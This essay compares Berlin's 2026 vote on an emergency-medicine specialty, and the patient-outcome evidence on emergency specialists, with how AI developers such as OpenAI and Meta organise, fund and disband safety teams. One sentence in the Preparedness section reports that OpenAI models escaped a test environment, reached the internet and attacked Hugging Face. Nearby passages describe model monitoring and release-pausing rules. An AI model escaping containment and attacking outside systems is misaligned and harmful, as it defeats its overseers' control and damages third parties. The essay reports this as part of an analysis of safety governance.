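Some 81 per cent of respondents said that care had improved since the additional qualification was introduced, 11 per cent saw no change, and the rest could not say. Respondents were less happy with what it taught. Trainers graded how well they could teach each field, and the others graded how well they had learned it, on the German school scale, where 1 is very good and 6 is a bad fail.

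| Field | Trainers | Holders | Still in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal medicine | 2.26 | 2.41 | 2.78 |
| General and abdominal surgery | 2.63 | 2.79 | 2.50 |
| General emergency medicine | 2.89 | 2.97 | 2.80 |
| Gynaecology and obstetrics | 3.23 | 3.77 | 3.24 |
| Psychiatry | 3.31 | 3.51 | 3.50 |
| Ophthalmology | 3.73 | 3.69 | 3.92 |

The large fields did reasonably well and the small ones poorly, and emergency medicine scored only about 3. One respondent wrote that in practice the two years had to cover the whole five-year European curriculum. A longer course would help with that, but not with missing departments or equipment. Other respondents pointed out that a hospital without an eye department cannot teach eye emergencies, and that some emergency departments don't own a slit lamp, the microscope for examining the eye. The working group accepted that only large hospitals could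 offer the full training.

In May, von Arnim told the delegates that they had the chance to fulfil "the wish of 86 per cent of the doctors in the emergency departments". That figure, which dominated the debate, came from a question about how a full specialty would change the quality of care in respondents' own departments. An improvement was expected by 86.3 per cent, no change by 7.8 per cent and worse care by 2 per cent. The survey had not asked whether they wanted the specialty to be introduced. The closest question was whether they would have chosen it for themselves if it had existed, and 62.7 per cent said yes, 20.6 per cent said no and 14.7 per cent could not answer. A doctor can believe that a specialty would improve the department and still be glad to have trained in another field, such as cardiology.

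The survey went to people who had, taught or were working towards a qualification in emergency medicine, and who would gain standing if the field became a specialty. It left out the trainees on short rotations and the surgeons and internists who take over the patients. If an AI company asked only its safety researchers whether a dedicated safety team would make its models safer, the answer would have the same weakness. The respondents do know the work first-hand, and 21 of them had worked in countries that have the specialty, so their view is still some evidence. But it is a forecast by people with a stake in the outcome. The survey did not measure what happened to patients, and the final report gives no response rate.

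In their comments, supporters wrote that young doctors had to take a detour of several years to reach the job they wanted, and that some lost interest on the way. One said that emergency doctors would stop being "career changers" who had found no place elsewhere. Another observed that a fall or a general decline does not fit any specialty's usual categories, which is true of the woman on the kitchen floor.

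As an alternative, two of the sceptics proposed that every trainee, in whatever specialty, spend six months in the emergency department treating all kinds of patients. This is the medical version of distributed safety work. The sceptics saw the six months as a way for everyone to acquire the basic skills, but the person running the department loses staff soon after they have learned the job. Von Arnim complained in the May debate that her colleagues often stayed for only half a year.

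### The vote of July 2026

The delegates met again on 1 July. About 70 medical students demonstrated outside for the specialty, according to the chamber's magazine, Berliner Ärzt:innen (2026). The medical associations had lobbied against it. In a letter, *Einführung eines Facharztes für klinische Akut- und Notfallmedizin* (2026), the surgeons' professional association (BDC) objected to a new handover between the emergency department and the wards. The anaesthetists argued that the specialty would cut emergency care off from the established fields.

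Inside, Wulf Pankow said he had opposed even the additional qualification when Berlin introduced it. He had changed his mind after ten years of experience, and now thought two years were too short for so broad a field. Eva Müller-Dannecker asked why Germany should hold out when 23 of the 27 EU countries had the specialty. EUSEM had counted only 16 around 2019. Several countries have recognised the specialty since then, and the two counts may be based on different definitions.

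Jörg Weimann called the European comparison a "labelling fraud", because the specialist Berlin had in mind would differ from the emergency physicians other countries train. He thought the city's central emergency departments already worked very well, partly thanks to the additional qualification. He also objected that two-thirds of the survey's respondents were senior or chief doctors who no longer had to work shifts. His figure matches the final report, in which 71 of the 102 respondents held such posts.

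One opponent, Thomas Werner, had chaired the working group. He thought the specialty could be good in principle, but hospitals were closing and saving money, and many already failed to keep the specialists that proper emergency care requires. He feared that managers would staff emergency departments with the new specialists alone, then let surgeons and neurologists do their night duty from home or abolish that duty altogether. He said he would see no problem if he could be sure the new doctors would be added to the existing ones. His objection was to how hospitals would use the specialty, so better training would not have answered it. The same thing could happen in a company that sets up a safety team, if product managers take it as permission to stop doing safety work themselves.

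Regine Held argued that emergency departments' real problems were staff shortages and long stays, and that a new title would solve neither. Helene Michler replied that these structural problems would improve only once the specialty existed. Neither had evidence from Germany, because the country has never tried the specialty.

Stefan Skonietzki preferred to take the matter to the national medical assembly instead, and Klaus-Peter Spies to the committee in which the federal and state chambers coordinate their training rules. Pankow answered that in his experience nobody could get a new specialty through that committee. Susanne von der Heydt warned that doctors who trained under a Berlin-only rule would be tied to Berlin. The supporters saw acting alone as an opportunity, because Berlin had done so with the additional qualification and the rest of the country had followed within a few years.

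The delegates voted by secret ballot. Eleven were in favour, 24 were against and two abstained.

The proposal lost by more than two to one, but not every delegate who voted against it opposed the specialty itself. Some objected to the timing and some to a single state making the decision. The chamber's president, Peter Bobbert, said after the count that the debate was not over.

American emergency doctors lost their first vote by a far wider margin than the Germans did, but won the second two years later, in 1979, after offering the other specialties seats on their board. In Berlin, the older specialties already had a compromise, the additional qualification. By most accounts it had improved emergency departments, and that improvement made the specialty look less urgent.

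### Since the vote

The campaign has moved to other states. In Baden-Württemberg, emergency doctors stood in the medical chamber's 2026 election and promised to work for the specialty. The candidates in DGINA's *Landesärztekammerwahl Baden-Württemberg* include the heads of emergency departments in Reutlingen, Winnenden and Mannheim. Those three qualified as anaesthetists or internists because Germany has no emergency specialty. They stood for the Marburger Bund, the hospital doctors' union, whose Berlin delegates had spoken on both sides of the debate.

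National politicians have meanwhile concentrated on where patients go. A law to reform emergency care passed the Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber that represents the states, on 20 November 2026. It provides for integrated emergency centres, where staff at a shared desk direct each patient either to the emergency department or to an out-of-hours practice. It is also meant to guide more people to the right place before they reach a hospital. DGINA's statement on the law, *Notfallreform passiert den Bundesrat* (2026), does not mention the specialty. In it, the society welcomes the law but complains that hospitals still lose money on complicated patients who do not need to be admitted.

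The reform could still affect the argument over a separate specialty. If the shared desks work, fewer people with minor complaints will reach the emergency doctors, and German practice will move back towards what Dick described. The remaining patients will be sicker and harder to sort. Supporters could argue that such patients need emergency specialists, while opponents could argue that the cardiologist should be called sooner.

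According to the students' position paper, there is no record of a country abolishing the specialty after introducing it. That is some evidence that the specialty does no obvious harm, but weaker evidence that it does good, because a specialty soon has professors, trainees and certificate holders who would resist its abolition. A state that introduces it should therefore expect to keep it. An additional qualification is easier to undo, since its holders can return to their first specialty.

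### Several models in the same country

Neither France nor Germany now fits the Franco-German model. French emergency specialists run the emergency department much as American ones do, and also go out in the SMUR car. German hospitals have central emergency departments for all kinds of patients, run by doctors whose official specialty is something else. The survey by Rief and colleagues found a similar mixture across Europe, with Franco-German, Anglo-American and hybrid systems side by side in nine countries.

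Some of this overlap may reflect disagreement among the people who answered, but much of it is probably real, because states, cities and even neighbouring hospitals organise emergency care differently. This variation makes it harder to compare the two models' results. A study that compares Germany with Britain is comparing two mixtures of the models, and the countries differ in their general practitioners, hospitals and paramedics as well as in whether emergency doctors have their own specialty.

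## What patient outcomes show about the two models

The Berlin survey recorded what doctors expected a specialty to do for patients. Other researchers have measured deaths, complications and waiting times. They have learned more about doctors in ambulances than about emergency specialists in hospitals, but Berlin's delegates were deciding only about the specialists.

### Advanced treatment before hospital

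Sending a doctor to the patient is worthwhile only if advanced treatment helps before the patient reaches hospital. Canadian researchers tested whether it does in the Ontario Prehospital Advanced Life Support (OPALS) studies, using paramedics instead of doctors. Ambulance crews already gave basic life support, including shocks from an automatic defibrillator. The services then added paramedics who could put a breathing tube into the windpipe and inject drugs into a vein, and the researchers compared patients treated before and after the change.

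The share of cardiac arrest patients who left hospital alive barely changed, at 5.1 per cent compared with 5.0 per cent before. The heart restarted in more patients (18.0 per cent, up from 12.9 per cent), and more lived long enough to be admitted (14.6 per cent, up from 10.9 per cent). The crews introduced the tube and the drugs together, so harm from one could have hidden a benefit from the other, according to *The role of adrenaline in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*. *Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study from Taipei, gives the paramedics' inexperience with the techniques as a possible reason for the result, but still calls OPALS "by far the best evidence".

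Stiell, Spaite and colleagues, in *Advanced life support for out-of-hospital respiratory distress*, made the same kind of comparison for people struggling to breathe. The study covered 8,138 patients in 15 cities, over six months before the change and six months after. Patient Care reported that the benefit fell short of the 2 per cent difference the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worth having. Many of the newly trained paramedics kept using the older techniques, so the study only partly tested the new ones.

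Advanced life support shows no sign of benefiting injured patients. *Advanced Life Support vs. Basic Life Support for Patients With Trauma* pools two controlled trials with 3,928 patients. In the advanced group 16.2 per cent died, compared with 13.9 per cent in the basic group. Chance could explain the difference.

More treatment at the scene is therefore not always better. This counts less against the German Notarzt than it might seem, because a doctor may do the same procedures more skilfully than a paramedic. *Benefits of targeted deployment of physician-led interprofessional pre-hospital teams* (Lavery, Aulakh and Christian, 2025) cites three earlier reviews in which doctors succeeded more often than paramedics at inserting breathing tubes, and had fewer complications.

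### Doctors compared with paramedics

Fischer, Kamp and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing emergency medical service systems*, followed 6,277 patients of four ambulance services between 2001 and 2004. The services in Bonn and in Cantabria, Spain, sent doctors, while those in Coventry and in Richmond, Virginia, sent paramedics. After a cardiac arrest, 35.6 per cent of patients reached hospital alive in Bonn and 30.1 per cent in Cantabria, compared with 11.9 per cent in Coventry and 9.2 per cent in Richmond. Fischer and colleagues attributed the difference to the better qualifications, training and experience of the crews in the doctor-based systems.

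The gap between Bonn and Richmond is large, but it is in how many patients reached hospital alive, and in Ontario that measure improved without any more patients going home. Richmond's figure also rose to 21.7 per cent when its crews began using a mechanical band to compress the chest, which closed nearly half of the gap without adding a doctor. Breathless patients' oxygen levels improved most in Bonn and Richmond, which use different models. Dick, defending the German system in *Anglo-American vs. Franco-German emergency medical services system*, claimed only that its survival figures after cardiac arrest matched those elsewhere in Europe and in the United States.

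Doctors show a more consistent advantage in reviews that pool many studies. Bøtker, Bakke and Christensen (2009), in *A systematic review of controlled studies*, found better survival with doctors in nine of 19 studies of injured patients and four of five studies of cardiac arrest, although the cardiac arrest studies were tiny. Lavery and colleagues reviewed 23 newer studies, covering more than 330,000 patients in ten countries, and found that the odds of dying were 20 per cent lower when a doctor led the team. If 20 in every 100 patients would have died with paramedics alone, about 17 would die with a doctor there. In nearly all the studies the paramedics could give advanced life support, so the doctors were not being compared with poorly trained crews.

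Only one of the 23 studies assigned patients at random, and it covered 375 Australians with severe head injuries. In the others, somebody decided which patients should get a doctor. In a Scottish study, the special critical care team's patients were typically 45 with an injury score of 17, while the other patients were typically 56 with a score of 9. In Niigata, Japan, cardiac arrest patients who got a doctor were typically 66, and the others 78. Researchers can adjust for age and injury scores, but not for everything the dispatcher heard on the phone. Timing also affects the comparison, because a doctor who arrives after the paramedics will miss the patients who have already recovered and those whom the crew has stopped trying to revive.

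The doctor usually joined the paramedics, so the patient also had more people providing care. Results varied considerably between studies, and Lavery and colleagues rate the evidence as low quality. They doubt that anyone will run large randomised trials, because many clinicians already believe in the benefit and would think it wrong to withhold a doctor.

Doctors at the scene probably help some critically ill patients, which counts in favour of the Notarzt and the SMUR, whatever the doctor's specialty.

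### Denmark reorganises its emergency departments

The largest study of a change inside hospitals comes from Denmark. In 2007 the country began closing small hospitals and sending nearly all emergency patients through a single entrance at the larger ones. Their emergency departments had to have specialists in internal medicine, general surgery, orthopaedic surgery, anaesthesia and radiology available day and night. Denmark staffed these departments with the established specialties, much as Germany does now, and did not recognise emergency medicine as a specialty until 2017.

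*Mortality before and after reconfiguration of the Danish hospital-based emergency healthcare system* (Flojstrup, Bogh and colleagues, 2022) examined 11.4 million unplanned hospital contacts between 2007 and 2016. Hospitals reconfigured at different dates, which makes it easier to separate the effects of the reform from those of nationwide events. For each hospital, the researchers projected the earlier trend in deaths forward and compared it with deaths after the reform. Three hospitals that had not yet reconfigured served as controls.

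The trend in deaths in hospital did not change. Deaths within 30 days kept falling, but very slightly more slowly than before. The same team had already found no change in how long patients stayed in hospital.

The researchers expected faster treatment to help with conditions where a delay of minutes matters, and the results roughly matched that prediction. The trend improved for major trauma, stroke, heart attack and aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst), but not for pneumonia or hip fracture. These are a few favourable results among many comparisons, so some may be due to chance.

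Before the reform, specialists were on call from home in the evenings and at night. After it, 30-day mortality fell among patients who arrived between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., as we would expect if having a specialist in the building helps. But it did not fall among patients who arrived between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m., even though their specialists had also been on call from home before the reform.

The reform also combined several changes, and by 2016 only about half of the hospitals had fully carried it out. Many patients had further to travel, and between 2011 and 2014 the country stopped letting people walk into an emergency department without a referral. The study is good evidence that the reform as a whole did not reduce deaths overall. It can't show what the specialists contributed, and it ended before the new specialty began.

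Vaughan and Browne (2023) point out in *Reconfiguring emergency and acute services* that deaths in both Ireland and Denmark were falling faster before centralisation than after it. They think care was improving for reasons unconnected with either country's reorganisation. Simply comparing deaths before and after would have made the reforms look responsible for an improvement that was already under way. An AI developer that sets up a safety team would find the team's effect even harder to measure, because it has only one company to observe, while the Danes had 23 hospitals.

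### Hospitals that introduced emergency training

Studies of single hospitals come closer to testing the training itself. The most striking results are from the university teaching hospital in Kigali, Rwanda, which introduced emergency medicine training in 2015. *Musculoskeletal Injuries and Outcomes Pre- and Post- Emergency Medicine Training Program* compares 674 patients with bone and muscle injuries treated before and after the training began. Deaths in the emergency department fell from 2.51 to 0.25 per cent, and complications such as infected wounds fell from 3.58 to 1.01 per cent. The average stay in the department fell from 5.3 days to 2.5.

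There were so few patients that the 90 per cent fall in deaths in the department works out at seven deaths before and one after. Patients also spent half as long in the department, which left less time for them to die there rather than on a ward. Deaths later in the hospital stay rose from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The drop in complications is more convincing, because moving patients to a ward sooner does not by itself keep their wounds clean.

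Even so, the new doctors did not solve the hospital's shortage of beds. In spring 2022 its most urgent patients typically waited 23 hours in the emergency department for a place elsewhere, according to *Epidemiology and outcomes of critically ill patients in the emergency department*. Kigali was also starting its first training programme in emergency medicine, whereas a German hospital would be replacing doctors who already hold the additional qualification or work beside colleagues who do, so it has much less room for improvement.

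A before-and-after study can also lead people to credit the wrong change. *The impact of emergency department segmentation and nursing staffing increase* describes a university hospital that rearranged its emergency department and added nurses, but no doctors. Mortality among its patients fell from 1.5 per cent one summer to 1.3 per cent the next. If the hospital had also hired emergency specialists that year, people would probably have credited them with the fall.

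A study in Karachi avoids this problem by comparing doctors who worked in the same department in the same year. Some had completed a one-year course in emergency medicine, and the others were still in training. *Clinical Outcomes Following the Implementation of a Novel One-Year Training Program* reports 32 deaths among the graduates' 12,394 patients (26 per 10,000) and 71 among the other group's 20,242 (35 per 10,000). The difference was not statistically significant. The graduates' patients stayed 49 minutes longer, on average. The study offers Berlin's delegates little guidance, because a one-year course is closer in length to Germany's additional qualification than to a five-year specialty, and because the comparison group were trainees, not experienced surgeons or internists.

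### Specialists, experience and the right to admit

The Netherlands may offer a fairer comparison, because some of its hospitals employed emergency physicians while others did not. In *Emergency departments in The Netherlands* (2013), Thijssen, Koetsenruijter and colleagues surveyed all 105 Dutch hospitals with an emergency department, using data from 2008 or 2009. Their questions included which emergency courses the doctors had taken. But a survey at one point in time cannot separate the effect of emergency physicians from that of other differences between the hospitals that hired them and those that did not. A well-run hospital, for example, may have been quicker both to hire emergency physicians and to send its other doctors on courses.

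A Korean hospital gave its emergency physicians a short-stay ward where they could admit and treat patients themselves, though other departments could use it too. *Effect of emergency physician-operated emergency short-stay ward on emergency department stay length* reports that the emergency physicians' patients spent an average of 7.1 hours in the emergency department before moving to the ward. Patients of other departments who went to the same ward spent 8.0 hours, and those bound for general wards spent 10.2. The delay matters because long stays in the emergency department are associated with more deaths, at least in countries where such stays are common, according to *The association between emergency department length of stay and hospital length*.

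The hour or so saved within the same ward is the most useful of these figures, because only the responsible doctors differed. One likely reason for the saving is that an emergency physician who has beds does not have to persuade another department to take the patient. If so, the benefit came more from authority over admissions than from training, and a hospital could give a surgeon the same authority. Of the emergency physicians' patients, 1.9 per cent died in hospital, against 4.1 per cent on the general wards, but a short-stay ward gets patients whom doctors expect to go home soon.

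Experience may explain part of what people attribute to the specialty. *The Impact of Emergency Physician Seniority on Clinical Efficiency* covers 44,383 adults, all treated by emergency physicians in three Taiwanese emergency departments. Patients of doctors with ten years' experience or less were more likely to die in the department than patients of more senior doctors, after adjustment for age, sex, urgency and hospital. The senior doctors were slower, taking 11.3 minutes to order the first test or treatment for urgent patients, compared with 9.4 minutes for the most junior group.

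All these doctors belonged to the same field, so the difference between them cannot come from having a specialty. It fits the view that years spent in the department matter, whatever certificate a doctor holds. That would give an AI developer more reason to keep people in safety work for a long time than to require a special qualification. The difference also suggests being cautious about judging either kind of worker by speed.

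### Why comparing countries settles little

*Characteristics and outcomes of emergency department patients across health care systems* (de Groot, Meijs and colleagues, 2024) compared nearly 1.2 million visits to emergency departments in the Netherlands, Denmark and Australia. Emergency physicians run the departments in Australia, while in the Netherlands they share the work with other specialties. In the Dutch and Danish hospitals, 1.6 per cent of patients died before leaving hospital, compared with 4.0 per cent in the Australian hospitals. Among patients over 75, the figure was more than 18 per cent in Australia and 4.5 per cent in the Netherlands.

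De Groot and colleagues do not believe that emergency specialists more than double the risk of death, although these figures would mean that if taken at face value. They point out that in Australia, older people die at home less often and go to hospital sooner than in the Netherlands, even when they have asked not to be resuscitated. Deaths in Australian hospitals therefore include some that would have happened at home in the Netherlands.

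Other differences would push the figures the opposite way. The Australian patients were younger, with a median age of 39 against 55 in both European countries. About three-quarters of them came without a referral, compared with a third of the Dutch, whose family doctors keep many minor cases away from hospital. Distances in Australia are longer, so some of the sickest people may die before they arrive. The three countries also pay for emergency care differently. The researchers could not adjust for any of these differences, because privacy law prevented them from sending individual patients' records across borders.

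Better data would help account for patients' age and illness, but many countries use different models side by side, so a national death rate would still average over them.

### How well the evidence supports the specialty

There is no strong evidence that the specialty affects patient outcomes. Weak evidence suggests that complications, and perhaps deaths, fall when a hospital with no emergency training introduces it. Some evidence also suggests that waits are shorter when emergency physicians can admit patients themselves, although the Karachi graduates' patients stayed longer. The evidence does not show that specialists reduce deaths in a rich country that already has well-equipped emergency departments. It does not show that they do harm either, but harm would be as hard to detect as a benefit.

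Only 5 to 20 per cent of return visits to emergency departments are related to inadequate care, according to *Emergency Department “Bounce-Back” Rates as a Function of Emergency Medicine Training Year*, and researchers do not agree on how soon a patient must return for the visit to count. Return visits are therefore an unreliable measure of care, even though hospitals already record them. AI developers would have a similar problem if they judged a safety team by the number of faults it reported, because the number could rise either because the team had become better at testing or because the models had become worse.

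Emergency specialists claim expertise in assessing patients who arrive without a diagnosis, so missed diagnoses would be a better test of the specialty. None of these studies compared how often emergency specialists and other doctors missed a dangerous illness. None of them compared fully trained emergency specialists with internists or surgeons who hold the additional qualification either, which was the choice Berlin's delegates faced.

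## How AI developers organise safety work

AI developers have tried dedicated safety teams, safety work spread across teams, and mixtures of the two. OpenAI has reorganised its safety work especially often and in public. Many of the people who left have spoken publicly about it, so outsiders know more about disputes there than at quieter companies.

### The Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The usual training methods depend on people judging a model's answers, which they may be unable to do when the model understands the subject far better than they do. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) proposed building an AI system roughly as good at this research as a human, checking that it could be trusted, and then running it on a very large scale. OpenAI hoped to solve the main technical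 problems within four years.

The Superalignment team had its own staff and managers. OpenAI recruited its members from the company's earlier alignment team, from other parts of the company and from outside. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. Researchers need this computing power because testing an idea on a large model requires many specialised chips.

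When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it said that many other teams would contribute and that its work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT would continue separately. By December 2023 the company had three safety units, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on deploying models safely, Superalignment on future systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on assessing the risks of the most advanced models. They replaced a trust and safety division whose head had left in July.

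### What happened to the 20 per cent

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got that share, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. It received a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

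One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent. If OpenAI had secured 1,000 chips by July 2023, the team would have had 200 chips throughout if the promise meant 20 per cent in every year, or 50 if it meant 5 per cent a year for four years. The company could instead have given the team 10 or 20 chips for three years and most of the total in the fourth. On that reading, OpenAI still had three years left to keep its promise when it broke up the team. The promise also covered only the chips secured by July 2023, so the promised chips would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company bought more.

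Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their company shares. But they agreed that the team got nothing close to 20 per cent, however the figure was interpreted, and Leike said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning.

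Sutskever never went back to work after Altman's return, and the sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over chips. The first American emergency residencies were similarly dependent, because other departments controlled their teaching posts and money. A safety team can have its own staff and managers and still depend on the rest of the company for the resources it needs most.

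### The break-up and the departures

Sutskever's departure became official in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that the company had to keep improving its safety work as its models became more powerful. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", and emphasised testing models under development over theories about how to make future ones safe. This is a reasonable argument for placing safety researchers near the people who train models, but it doesn't address Leike's complaint about computing power, which testing also requires.

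John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who led alignment work, left for its competitor Anthropic that August, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. The same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI* that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and about 16 were left. OpenAI uses the term AGI for autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo thought those who left had given up one by one as the company turned towards products, and said that people who cared mainly about AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized".

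Kokotajlo had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders, and he could not speak for everyone else who resigned. But he also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could do similar work, and that other employees worked on the safety of current models. So the team's break-up did not end all of its research. The loss of about 14 specialists is stronger evidence of a decline, although the field kept the skills of Schulman and Leike, who both went on to do alignment work at Anthropic.

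### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, and the group he led, AGI Readiness, was broken up. The group had advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), Brundage had run into difficulties over what he could publish. He said the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, would take over part of the group's work, but did not say where all the other staff would go.

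A month earlier, Altman had announced another group, Mission Alignment, led by Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams (Platformer, *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*). Achiam became "chief futurist" and left the company in July.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did, so it is unclear whether closing it meant losing a safety team. Platformer describes its purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) uses OpenAI's own description of a group that would keep AI systems safe, trustworthy and consistent with human values. Ftrain quotes a different wording of the same article, in which the group existed to explain the mission to employees and the public. Gizmodo's *Yet another safety leader at OpenAI has left* suggests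 that the team succeeded the Superalignment team, probably because of the similar name. But seven people promoting a mission could not have replaced 25 machine-learning researchers. If Mission Alignment mostly did communications, closing it removed little safety research, testing or engineering.

### Safety reports to research

The next reorganisation affected many more people. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems since 2024, announced in July 2026 that he was leaving. His job covered the alignment of models, the rules that training rewards them for following, and tests for dangerous abilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who took the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became interim head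 of safety systems under Glaese. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). Chen also told Wired, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, that OpenAI was training and releasing models faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. If a new model is ready every few weeks, a separate team that sees it only at the end has little time to find and fix problems. A manager who oversees both research and safety can involve the safety staff earlier. But that manager also has to weigh their objections against the research plans, and people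 higher up may never hear of a disagreement that the manager has settled.

Gizmodo thought the change might simply show an immature industry still working out where safety checks belong, and found no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting the checks to release products sooner. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several other departures from safety posts that summer, including that of Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. The wider wave of executive departures came as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, and a source told Axios that it was a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. Many of those who left, such as the chief revenue officer, did not work on safety, so the departures alone are poor evidence of a campaign against safety staff.

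### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them, at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

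OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the outlet's article, had originally presented the closure as fact. The spokesperson said that separate research leaders covered cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had described much the same division of work. The disagreement is mostly over whether leaders in different groups who share a boss still count as one team.

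Nobody appears to have lost a job. *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (fame systems, 2026) repeats the newspaper's report that Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness only since February, was moving to other work. The title counts three teams, but the number depends on which groups count as safety teams. The total is four in a little over two years if it includes Superalignment, AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness, but two if it excludes the groups whose work was mainly advice or communication. OpenAI disputes one of those two.

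According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the change would bring safety, security, research and model development closer together. One person inside the company said staff were worried that it was not paying enough attention. Constantin mainly objected that no single team now held "the whole picture". OpenAI could answer that Jain does, but Jain also manages the rest of the company's safety work.

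### People, budgets and powers

A change in the organisation chart shows little about how much safety work a company does. People may do the same work under a new manager, or keep their titles while spending most of their time on something else. A team can have its own staff and managers but never get the computing power it was promised, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team. The authority to delay a model may belong to a committee that the reorganisation didn't affect. Reporting lines, daily work, computing power and the authority to delay a model therefore have to be tracked separately, and the events at OpenAI in August 2026 show how far they can diverge.

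OpenAI did not withdraw its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets its rules for dangerous abilities, when it reorganised the team. Under the 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. On 7 August, about a week after the team's reported break-up, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

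The rules therefore still had force without the old team, though one week is a short test. The old team may well have prepared the evaluations that triggered the rules, and new models will need new evaluations. If nobody has time to write them, the rules could stay in force but be triggered less often.

The budget for safety work is harder to judge. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reward-based post-training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it looked for more evidence that its methods were safe. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company shifted resources towards safety.

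The company estimated that its new system for monitoring current models used computing power equal to about 20 per cent of the inference it monitored. Inference means running a model, as opposed to adjusting its numbers. The 20 per cent that OpenAI promised in 2023 was a share of all the chips it had secured, and was meant for research on future systems. Computing power for monitoring may be easier to protect than computing power for research. The Superalignment team had to ask for extra chips, and managers could refuse each request without breaking any rule. A company that requires monitoring for every risky run has to provide the computing power each time or openly change the requirement. However, this doesn't provide computing power for research into problems that monitoring can't catch.

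Figures for computing power can also mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in the week after 7 August, the number of chips assigned to models in Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent. The percentages are of different totals, so they don't show how much work stopped overall. They also don't show how many chips went to safety research, because safety and product teams can run experiments on the same model.

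Outsiders know least about the staff. OpenAI named the subject areas and the head of safety, but did not say how many people worked in each area or how much of their time they spent on it. Without those numbers, an outsider cannot tell whether the Preparedness staff kept doing the same work.

### OpenAI's mixed arrangement

OpenAI described a mixed structure in August 2026. The leaders for each kind of danger report to Jain, the head of safety. Under the July reorganisation, the safety teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research. Senior management approves the safeguards. A committee of the nonprofit that oversees the company can demand more safeguards or halt a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026).

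Ordinary researchers at OpenAI have safety duties too. If the monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people who want the training run to finish therefore share responsibility for stopping it, much as any doctor in a hospital has to start resuscitation when someone collapses. This works best when the alert is clear and the response is simple. It gives less guidance on who would spend weeks finding out why the model behaved that way.

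### Meta and Microsoft

Meta took the distributed approach further. In November 2023 it split up its Responsible AI team, formed in 2019. Most members went to the group that builds generative AI products, and others to the group that runs the company's AI infrastructure. Meta said they would be closer to the products and would still support responsible AI work across the company. Product managers now set most of their priorities.

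According to press reports at the time, the old team had little autonomy, had to negotiate at length before its proposals were acted on, and had already shrunk through layoffs. Some of its members may have achieved more after moving to product teams, where people can see a fault early and fix it without writing to another department. This is hard to confirm because outsiders could no longer distinguish their work from ordinary engineering. Meta had also made no promise of computing power against which anyone could check the result.

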